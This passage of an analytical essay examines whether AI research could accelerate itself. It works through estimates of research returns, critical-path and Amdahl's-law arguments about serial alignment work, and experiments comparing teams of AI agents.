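The low figure in the fourth row comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations they studied raised efficiency by a factor of 6,930, but improvements that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. The rest depended on training ever larger models. If that pattern is inherent to algorithms, progress could nearly stop once compute stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements for large models because companies were building such models. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for other improvements.

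Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50 percent success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli then uses METR's set of tasks to convert longer horizons into a share of research work. In that set, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31) once T exceeds four hours. Each doubling of the horizon in this range therefore automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

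The resulting capability returns are 3.45, above the threshold of 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The interval for the efficiency returns is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. The ranges are partly a matter of judgment and the model leaves out compute for experiments, so this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

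The simulation is more useful for showing how much the measurement of efficiency growth matters. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. The capability estimate is also limited because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Research projects often have neither, and the longest task with a measured human time took only 18.5 hours.

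Cunningham and colleagues ask how useful each improvement in AI has been to researchers. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power all roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Given these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

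To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would work out to only about 4 percent per point.

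But the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but they also cite one estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold rate would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though a twofold gain would not.

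### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been up to October 2025, according to the conclusions Mowshowitz quotes. Because METR had access to internal data, its estimate is better evidence of a speed-up than surveys of how productive people feel.

It does not determine λ, though. If we ignore rising difficulty, doubling the pace takes twice the research input when λ is 1, 3.2 times when it is 0.6 and nearly six times when it is 0.39, as in chess. To choose between these values of λ, we would need to know how much Anthropic's effective research input had grown, including the work done by AI.

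The estimate does not determine r either, because a large one-off increase in AI labour can temporarily double the pace even if r is below 1. A twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. A pace that kept rising after staff and compute stopped growing would be evidence for an explosion.

### Why similar data give different answers

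Much of the disagreement about r comes from the choice of input. Dividing Tadepalli's average rate of efficiency growth by the growth of staff at leading AI laboratories gives an r of 1.07. Dividing it by the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which was only about 23 percent a year, gives 4.4. Counting experimental compute as well as laboratory staff lowers r to 0.8. Each choice is defensible, because leading laboratories do much of the important work but also use ideas from everyone else, and testing those ideas requires compute.

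Another problem with headcounts is that company totals often include sales and operations staff. This does not affect the estimate of r if the proportions stay constant, since r depends only on growth rates. But if research staff grew more slowly than total staff, using the totals overstates the growth of input and makes the estimate of r too low.

The growth of compute biases the estimates in the other direction. Suppose staff, research compute and efficiency all double each year. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff gives an r of 1. But if labour and compute contributed equally, doubling the staff alone would have had only half the effect on efficiency. An explosion driven by software alone would add AI labour without adding chips, so the historical ratio overstates what that labour could do. Chan, Winter and colleagues list this among the main reasons r may be lower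 than the estimates suggest. They also give reasons it may be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

Most estimates also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the efficiency of using a trained model. The two may have different returns. Estimates also often measure efficiency growth and staff growth over different periods. For example, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth measured mainly between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth measured since late 2022. If hiring had slowed by 2024, the correct denominator would be smaller and r would be higher.

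Finally, full automation would increase research input far beyond the range of the data. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a day, so this is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would be a ten-thousandfold increase. If the equation still held, research would go 40 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, 10,000 times as fast with a λ of 1, and 400,000 times as fast with a λ of 1.4. The last two are absurd for research that needs experiments. A value of λ estimated from a threefold increase in staff may be useless for predicting the effect of a ten-thousandfold increase.

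### Safety research

There appears to be no comparable estimate of λ, β or r for safety research. None of the studies above attempts one, and Cunningham and colleagues' inventory of the available data contains no measure of safety progress.

Safety research has figures for input, such as the 77 percent rise in OpenAI's documented weeks of safety and alignment work, but it lacks a measure of output. OpenAI's data therefore fit very different values of r equally well. If the stock of safety knowledge had doubled over the same period, the simple ratio would give an r of 1.2, similar to many estimates for AI software. If the stock had grown by 20 percent, r would be 0.32, the same as Bloom and his co-authors' figure for the US economy.

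A safety equivalent of algorithmic efficiency would track how much research or computing power it takes to reach a set level of protection against a particular failure. It would compare models of similar capability, so that a better model doesn't count as better safety research. This should be possible for individual problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a safety research problem on which AI systems found better solutions than human experts did, so at least some safety results can be measured well enough to compare.

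Combining many such problems into one stock would still require weights, and progress on the measurable problems might differ from progress on the others. Until someone collects such a series, a forecaster who applies an r estimated for AI software to safety research is assuming that both fields get the same returns from extra effort.

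## Chains of results that must come in order

The estimates of λ, β and r are based on total effort and total progress, so they leave out which results have to wait for others. A planner can include this by listing the tasks in a project, how long each one takes and which other tasks must finish first. Builders have scheduled skyscrapers this way since the 1960s.

### The critical path

Suppose a small team wants a safeguard against AI systems that lie. Each task occupies one person.

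| Task | Years | Must wait for | Can start late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect examples of lying | 1 | nothing | 2 years |
| B. Work out how models represent beliefs | 3 | nothing | 0 |
| C. Build a lie detector | 2 | A and B | 0 |
| D. Find a way to correct the lies | 2 | C | 0 |
| E. Build a test environment | 2 | nothing | 5 years |
| F. Combine and test everything | 1 | D and E | 0 |

The work comes to 11 researcher-years, so one person needs 11 years. The longest chain, or critical path, runs through B, C, D and F and takes 8 years. Two people can finish in 8 years if one follows the critical path while the other does A and E, and adding a third person would not shorten this.

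Finishing E instantly would not help either, because nothing on the critical path depends on it. Cutting B from three years to six months would save two years rather than two and a half, because C could not start until A was finished.

For any such project, let W be the total work, N the number of researchers and L the length of the longest chain. The completion time T is then at least

T ≥ max(W/N, L)

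N people can do at most N researcher-years of work in a year, so T is at least W/N. T is also at least L, because nobody can finish the longest chain in less time than that. Chekuri and Kim (2009), in *Approximation Algorithms*, prove both limits for computer processors. They also prove that T is at most W/N + L if nobody stays idle while a task is available. While everyone is busy, the team does N researcher-years of work a year, which can last for at most W/N years. When someone is idle, every available task is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That can last for at most L years.

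The amount of labour is the tighter limit until the number of researchers reaches W/L, after which the chain is. Hiring stops helping once there are enough people to work through the chain without delay. In the example, W/L is 1.4, so two people are enough.

All this assumes that the length of each step is fixed. If ten people can do a step in a tenth of the time, hiring also shortens the chain. L should therefore be the calendar time the chain takes when each step is staffed with however many people would finish it fastest.

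### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same problem when they began to build machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) argued that the speedup would be disappointing because about 40 percent of the instructions in typical programs were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and seemed to have to run one after another. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing.

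The paper contains no equations, but engineers now write its argument as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time goes to work that can be sped up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If nine hours of a ten-hour job are sped up tenfold, those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes. The remaining hour is unchanged, so the whole job takes 1.9 hours, which is only about 5.3 times as fast as before.

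| Share of the work that speeds up | Tenfold on that share | Hundredfold | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In a note on the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on larger problems the sequential part can become negligible. Suppose a safety team spends one year designing a test and then nine researcher-years applying it to different behaviours. Nine people would finish in two years, and adding more people could never reduce the total to less than one year. But ninety people could test ten times as many behaviours in the same two years. A field that wants to study more questions can therefore use far more people than one that needs a particular result by a particular date.

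### Soares's argument about serial time

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used a model of this kind to argue against a common defence of AI research. The defence is that research which advances both capability and safety does good on balance if it advances safety more than capability.

Soares supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. (He thought a more realistic picture was 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 researcher-years form four 25-year pieces, which people can work on in parallel but can't finish in less than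 25 years.

| Researchers | Shortest time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 25 years |

Forty researchers finish the work forty times as fast as one, because the long serial pieces overlap with one another and with everything else. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to ten times, since a tenth of the work is serial. The length of the longest chain limits the field, and the serial share of the work is a poor guide to that length.

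Suppose AGI is 26 years away, so that a field with enough researchers finishes with a year to spare. A project that immediately completed all 900 researcher-years of divisible work but brought AGI forward by two years would leave the field too little time, because the long pieces would still take 25 years and only 24 would be left. Soares calls the lost two years "a death sentence". Measured in researcher-years, the project would do nine tenths of the safety research needed, while AGI would arrive only 8 percent sooner.

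The favourable ratio is misleading because it gives the project full credit for work that would have been finished in time anyway. The two lost years matter more, because time was the only scarce resource.

Soares also answers a capability researcher who thinks alignment is hard mainly because nobody has an advanced AI to study, and who promises to stop just before reaching AGI. He expects disaster to follow within a handful of years at most, because several groups would make the same discoveries, companies would publish them or fail to guard them, and excited people would convince themselves that going ahead was fine. The researcher might reply that new talent and money would fit an enormous number of researcher-years into even a few years. Soares thinks this would help only if little of the remaining work is serial.

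Soares argues mostly from history that much of alignment research is serial. General relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. In other cases, a field grew up around slightly wrong ideas, and replacing them took a new generation that had been trained in those ideas but wasn't attached to them. If alignment needs three such generational changes, Soares thinks even 25 years would be fast.

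These examples show that some theories took a long time to develop, but they are famous cases, so we can't infer from them how often research takes that long. They also vary in length. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, which is long for one step but much less than 25 years.

Soares thinks some safety work can be done in parallel. Many people can observe the behaviour of existing models at the same time, and engineering also divides well once somebody has worked out what to build. Countries at war have sometimes sped up engineering enormously by adding people and money. He claims that alignment has not reached that stage, and that nobody yet knows how to solve it even in principle. People who expect adequate safeguards to come from steady improvement of today's methods will put L much lower, and the argument loses most of its force for them.

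### What the argument depends on

The result also depends on two numbers that Soares chose: the time until AGI and the size of the workforce. The table varies both.

| Researchers | AGI arrives in | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 years | Needs 25 years: succeeds | Needs 25, has 24: fails |
| 20 | 26 years | Needs 50 years: fails | Needs 25, has 24: fails |
| 100 | 30 years | Needs 25 years: succeeds | Needs 25, has 28: succeeds |
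| 20 | 30 years | Needs 50 years: fails | Needs 25, has 28: succeeds |

The project causes failure in one of the four cases. With 20 researchers and 30 years, it turns failure into success, because there was enough time but too little labour. Soares's conclusion holds only if there are enough people to do the divisible work and AGI arrives soon after the longest chain ends.

If AGI were ten years away, the 25-year pieces would fail with or without the project, because two more years would not be enough to finish them. Soares's median forecast was less than "decades", though he expected more time in the futures that go well. Someone who is sure that alignment needs a long chain has reason to plan for the futures with more time, since the chain cannot be finished in the others. Someone less sure should also plan for the futures with little time, where divisible work may be all that anyone can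 finish.

The argument also assumes that the project does not shorten the long pieces. If the research also cut three years from each of them, that saving would outweigh the two years lost. Soares accepts this, and he is more favourable to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, even where it might advance capability, partly because he thinks its progress is mostly serial.

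### Capability research has chains too

The project must also bring AGI forward, and it may not if capability research has a critical path of its own. As Trammell notes, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. If a safety project improves a part of AI development that is off this critical path, that improvement won't make AGI arrive sooner.

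In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the capability chain to be shorter. He thought that people could cobble together an unsafe AI from many separate pieces, with help from raw computing power, whereas "friendly AI" (FAI), his term for AI that is safe by design, would need mathematical insights that build on one another. He concluded that slower economic growth might improve the odds of FAI, since it would postpone unsafe AI and leave more time for those insights.

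A developer who wants AGI can also take any route that works, so if there are several, only the chain on the quickest one matters. The same is true of safety if any one of several safeguards would be enough. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore depends on there being fewer ways to make AI safe than to make it powerful.

Suppose safety and capability each need a chain of four steps completed in order, and at any moment the next step is equally likely to come from either field. Safety then has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows how a project that immediately completes some of the steps would change that chance.

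| What the project completes | Chance that safety finishes first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One capability step and any amount of safety work off the chain | 34% |
| One capability step and one safety step | 50% |
| One capability step and two safety steps | 69% |
| Two safety steps and capability work off the chain | 81% |

The claim that two units of safety outweigh one of capability is correct here when both kinds of unit are steps on their critical paths, but not when only the capability work is on its path. Soares's impression was that the second case usually applied to people who made the claim, but he offered no data on this.

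Speeding up the steps themselves changes the comparison again. Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), replied to Yudkowsky that growth without a larger population lets each person do more in a lifetime, because machines take over the chores. One researcher can then finish a sequence of work that would otherwise have passed to a successor, who would have had to start afresh. If growth gave researchers 10 percent more working time each year, Soares's 25-year pieces would take 22.7 years, which would more than make up for the two lost years. AI systems that shorten steps could have the same effect on a larger scale.

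*Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020) cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as seeming to reject Yudkowsky's view. Asked in an interview whether speeding up both safety and capability by 20 percent would be good, Christiano thought the effects would roughly cancel out in the long term. But that answer is compatible with Soares's model. If everything goes 20 percent faster, the long pieces take 20.8 years, AGI arrives in 21.7, and safety still finishes first. Soares and Christiano would disagree only about whether faster AI development speeds up the serial part of safety research.

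### Steps of uncertain length

Nobody knows in advance exactly how long a research step will take. Suppose that a step consists of finding an insight, and that researchers have the same chance of finding it each month, however long they have already looked. The mathematical conjectures that AI Impacts studied fit this pattern. If the average wait is m years, the chance of finishing within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m). For example, a step that takes 20 years on average has a 39 percent chance of finishing within 10.

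Now divide the same 20 years into four steps that average five years each, where nobody can start one until the previous one is complete. The chance of finishing all four within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/5

For ten years, x is 2 and the chance is 14 percent.

| Years available | One step averaging 20 years | Four steps averaging 5 | Ten steps averaging 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
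| 5 | 22% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 40 | 86% | 96% | 99.5% |

If a single step and a chain of steps are both expected to take 20 years, the chain is less likely to finish early, because several of its steps would have to go quickly. The chain is also more likely to be complete after 40 years, because long delays tend to average out across its steps. An expert's estimate of "about 20 years" is therefore of little use to a planner with a ten-year deadline unless the expert also says how many steps there are.

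Losing two years also reduces a chain's chance of success by a larger proportion. Moving a ten-year deadline to eight years lowers the chance from 39 to 33 percent for the single step, a drop of about a sixth, and from 14 to 8 percent for the four steps, a drop of nearly half.

Soares's example changes in the same way. Suppose each of his 25-year pieces is a chain of five steps that average five years each. One such chain has a 59 percent chance of finishing within 26 years and a 52 percent chance of finishing within 24. The safeguard needs all four chains, so if their delays are independent, its chance of being ready in time falls from 12 percent to 7.5 percent. Losing two years no longer decides the outcome, but it still cuts the chance of success by about 40 percent. The field's chances were also much worse to begin with than the fixed version implied, since it had only one chance in eight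 of success even with a year more than each chain takes on average.

The constant monthly chance is an extreme assumption. Some steps, such as training a model or running a long study, take a fairly predictable time, so the fixed version is more accurate for them.

### Researchers who don't stack

In 2023 Soares gave another reason to think that alignment needs a lot of calendar time. He wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people does not cut the time it needs to about a quarter. In his experience, the most capable newcomers start their own research programmes instead of speeding up someone else's. He cited Yudkowsky and Christiano as two leading researchers whose programmes did not help each other. He thought that assistants and other support might double the speed of one such researcher.

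This claim is about how well people combine their efforts, not whether results must come in order. But difficulty combining efforts and the need to work in order make each other worse. For example, the chain of four steps averaging five years each would take 20 years on average, and only ten are available.

| Who works on it | Chance of finishing within 10 years |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 14% |
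| Four researchers with separate programmes, any of which would be enough | 46% |
| Four researchers who share each insight as soon as one of them finds it | 96% |

The four who share look for the same insight at the same time, so each step takes them 1.25 years on average instead of five. The four with separate programmes must each complete a whole chain alone. If the problem were a single step averaging 20 years, sharing would make no difference, and both groups would have an 86 percent chance. Failure to stack therefore does the most harm when a problem has many intermediate results that others could have built on.

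The 96 percent figure is optimistic because it ignores crowding. Soares's claim is based on one person's impression of a small number of theorists. It probably applies much less to researchers who test existing models with shared tools and can often use a colleague's result the day it appears.

### When nobody knows the chain

Researchers rarely have a complete list of tasks and may not learn that a step exists until they reach it, so they usually can't make sure that someone is always working on the critical path. In Soares's example, suppose that all 100 researchers begin with five-year pieces because those look more tractable. The four long pieces then start in year five and end in year 30, four years after AGI. This mistake loses more time than the project that Soares warned against.

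Chekuri and Kim show that N workers who never sit idle while a task is available will, even in a bad order, take at most 2 − 1/N times as long as they would with the best possible order. But taking nearly twice as long could easily be too slow, and adding people doesn't always help. Graham (1966) proved in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* that when tasks depend on one another, adding processors can make the whole job take longer.

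A research team can have the same trouble. Suppose a nine-month experiment needs a three-month design first, and four analyses of four months each need a data set that takes two months to build. There are also two unrelated jobs of two months each. Whenever team members are free, they take the first available job on a list that starts with the design, followed by the unrelated jobs, the data set, the analyses and finally the experiment.

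With three people, the data set isn't ready when the design is finished, so whoever did the design goes straight on to the experiment, and the team finishes in 12 months. With four people, the data set is ready after two months and everyone is soon busy with analyses, so nobody is free to start the experiment until month six. The team finishes in 15 months. Moving the experiment to the top of the list would bring this back to 12, but only someone who knew it was on the critical path would think to do this. By Graham's formula, going from three workers to four can make a job take at most one and a half times as long.

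Parallel work can also show which results must come in order, or shorten the chain. In the lie-detection project, small experiments in the first year might show that a detector works without any theory of how models represent beliefs. The longest chain would then fall from eight years to six. The team could also save time by guessing. If the detector could turn out in four different ways, four people could each design a correction method for one version while the detector was still being built. Three of the designs would be useless, but the project would finish two years earlier. Work that looks parallel can therefore save a lot of serial time, which makes Soares's distinction harder to apply to a particular project.

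Uncertainty about the chain is also a reason not to start too soon. In a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces existential risk, Ord compared deep research to a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. A long enough chain would justify starting early, because adding people later cannot make up for lost time. But he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He weighed it against what he called nearsightedness, which is that people know little about which problems will matter decades from now. He thought that specific research could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value if done early rather than later.

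If AGI is 26 years away, researchers could wait more than two decades to start a two-year chain and use that time to choose their problem well, but they would have to start a 25-year chain almost immediately. Hardly anyone has tried to measure which length is closer to the truth for alignment. In Soares's example, though, only four people work on the long pieces. Even if the field had to start ten candidates for each piece to be reasonably sure of including the right one, it would need forty people, and a field of several hundred could spare them while everyone else worked on problems that are easier to see.

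## More researchers at once or faster researchers

A project that already has enough people for every step in its longest chain of dependent steps gains little from hiring more, but researchers who think faster could still shorten those steps. AI makes this a practical choice, because a company can use the same chips to run many copies of an AI researcher or fewer copies at a higher speed. Forecasts often multiply the number of copies by their speed and treat the product as research labour, as if the two were interchangeable.

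### A ceiling on parallel work

The equation for producing ideas allows any pace of progress if enough researchers work at the same time. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that economists have validated such equations against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

Trammell's only change to the equation is to make the effective research input whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If a company has AI labour equivalent to a million researchers, but its tools can keep only 50,000 usefully busy, research goes only as fast as it would with 50,000. Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can make good use of more compute.

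No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model). Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

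Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, which faster chips can reduce but extra chips cannot. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and spread out over promising directions.

Coordination may improve suddenly when AI takes over research from people. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But because they are so similar, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

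After automation, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, with AI doing all the research on a fixed amount of compute, so the AI workforce doubles whenever efficiency, A, doubles. It assumes that the ceiling is already the limiting factor and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of A | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the 11th doubling |
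|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 3 months |
| 74% | 95% | 7 months |
| 59% | 100% | 12 months |
| 41% | 107% | 24 months |
| 0% | 132% | 192 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling keeps up with the AI workforce, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the workforce but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, the explosion takes longer. In the second row, the equation reaches infinity after about 18 years instead of 8. If the ceiling only just offsets the growing difficulty, growth is exponential. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but it does not keep raising it. In the last two rows, progress slows down.

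In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, the historical data behind estimates of r contain almost no information about the ceiling.

Trammell proposes measuring it directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling moves. Trammell's longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, researchers could have found them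 at the same time. If one helps only in combination with the other, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### Number against speed

The duplication exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It doesn't describe what happens when the same researchers work faster. If a field's whole staff thinks and acts a hundred times as fast, and its experiments speed up too, the field simply does a hundred days' work each day. Nobody duplicates any more work than before, and each researcher can still build on what the others have finished. With N researchers working at s times human speed, the pace of progress is therefore proportional to

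s × N^λ

The table shows three ways of increasing labour a hundredfold.

| Change in the workforce | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many researchers | 10 times | 40 times |
| 10 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 32 times | 63 times |
| Same number, each 100 times as fast | 100 times | 100 times |

A model that uses total labour, s × N, as its research input would give the top figure in each column for all three rows. It would also wrongly equate a tool that doubles the speed of existing staff with hiring a second team.

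A critic argued that one of Tom Davidson's earlier models underestimated how hard it is to divide research among parallel workers. Davidson replied that a large penalty for parallel work would make the arrival of AI researchers more important, because a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. Halving the number of copies and doubling their speed keeps the total amount of thinking the same but raises the pace of research by 41 percent if λ = 0.5, and by 15 percent if λ = 0.8.

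Davidson also suspected that data on human research exaggerate the penalty. When spending on a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average recruit is less able, so each extra dollar buys less research even if nobody duplicates another's work. The decline in ability would not affect copies of an AI, which do not get worse as their number grows.

His argument matters for Soares's claim that alignment contains pieces of work that take 25 years however many people work on them. If those pieces were all thought, researchers working at a hundred times human speed would finish them in three months. But experiments don't speed up when the people or AIs who design them think faster. If a tenth of the 25 years were spent waiting for experiments, each piece would still take 2.7 years. An AI able to do such work might also be close to the AGI that sets the deadline.

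Training runs impose a similar limit on capability research. They can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. If each new model needs nine months of thinking followed by a three-month run, thinking a hundred times as fast cuts the nine months to less than three days but makes the whole cycle only 3.9 times as fast. No increase in thinking speed can make the cycle more than four times as fast.

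Companies may be able to avoid some of the waiting. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and that more efficient methods let them reach a given capability with less training. It is unclear how much these methods can help, and there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes will hold AI research back. Faster researchers could also use the waiting time. During a three-month training run, someone thinking at a hundred times human speed could spend the equivalent of 25 years thinking about what to try next.

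Better software may increase the number of AI researchers more than their speed. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold improvement might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. With λ = 0.5, the extra copies would multiply the pace of research by about 32, and the faster thinking would multiply it by four. But Forethought's scenario starts with 30,000 AI researchers who already think 30 times as fast as people. If they took over from 3,000 human researchers of equal ability, their speed would multiply the pace by 30, and their greater number would multiply it by about three. Speed would therefore contribute more than numbers when AI first takes over, but less as software improves afterwards.

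### Experiments with groups of agents

Several teams have run experiments of roughly the kind Trammell proposes. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) entered an AI system in 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The system keeps a pool of candidate solutions. Whenever one of its agents is free, that agent takes one from the pool and tries to improve it, or sometimes takes two and tries to combine them. Each agent has its own GPU, a chip suited to AI work.

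The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the system beat. In the bottom row, eight agents made every attempt without seeing any earlier solution, and the system kept the best attempt. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points.

| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs, shared pool | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
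| 8 GPUs, shared pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no shared pool | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four GPUs with a shared pool did as well in three hours as one GPU did in 24. Four times the input therefore gave about eight times the speed, which is more than a perfect division of the work would give. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that searching in several directions at once keeps the system from getting stuck. Going from four GPUs to eight made hardly any difference. No single value of λ fits both steps, because it would have to be above 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second. The pattern looks more like a limit on how much extra GPUs can help, although the results would also flatten out because the score cannot exceed 100.

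Without the shared pool, eight GPUs were faster than one at first but ended at about the same level. This comparison probably overstates the value of sharing, because the agents in the bottom row couldn't build on their own earlier attempts either, whereas the single agent could.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents. For N agents working for t hours, with logarithms to base 10,

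score = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The formula fits closely, but it assumes that enough agents can achieve a nearly perfect score in any length of time, the kind of assumption Trammell rejects. According to the formula, about 1,400 agents could achieve in three hours the score that eight agents achieve in 72 hours. Achieving it in ten minutes would take more than 10²² agents. In reality, no number of agents could do that in every competition, because a single training run can take hours.

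*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, ranging from speeding up GPU programs to writing proofs that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could have its attempts scored automatically. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams whose members could all post findings to a shared forum.

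Sharing helped small teams considerably. On a task of classifying the points of a network, a single agent scored 52 on average and the best of ten independent agents scored 69. A team of ten, using the same amount of labour, scored 79. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average.

Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such a large team. On two of those tasks, the single team also did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Its members tended to copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but in a large team it also makes everyone converge on the same approach. Separate teams can pursue different approaches, and keeping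 the best of their results adds a further gain, which grows roughly as √(2 ln N) for N teams.

The evidence on large teams is limited because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only unread posts and the newest ones. Some of the loss may therefore come from a poor forum, which better parallelization technology could fix.

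Wang and colleagues also tried giving each team a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. Managed teams did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents on all three tasks reported. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's findings only through it.

A different kind of leader seems to help. The leader agent in *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives each researcher agent a different approach and passes on useful findings, but lets each one work on the whole problem. It may refer an unsolved difficulty to only one additional agent, so that the whole team doesn't get drawn into the same uncertain diagnosis.

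In seven comparisons, agents that combined specialised roles with sharing produced GPU programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those from agents that shared without specialised roles. In at least one case, therefore, sharing without specialised roles produced slower programs than not sharing at all.

Giving agents more time does not necessarily help them either. On the network task, doubling an agent's working time from six to twelve hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely reason. As agents accumulate a history of attempts, they make smaller changes and reason less about each one. In a programming contest, the typical edit by a team of four shrank from about 150 lines to 30.

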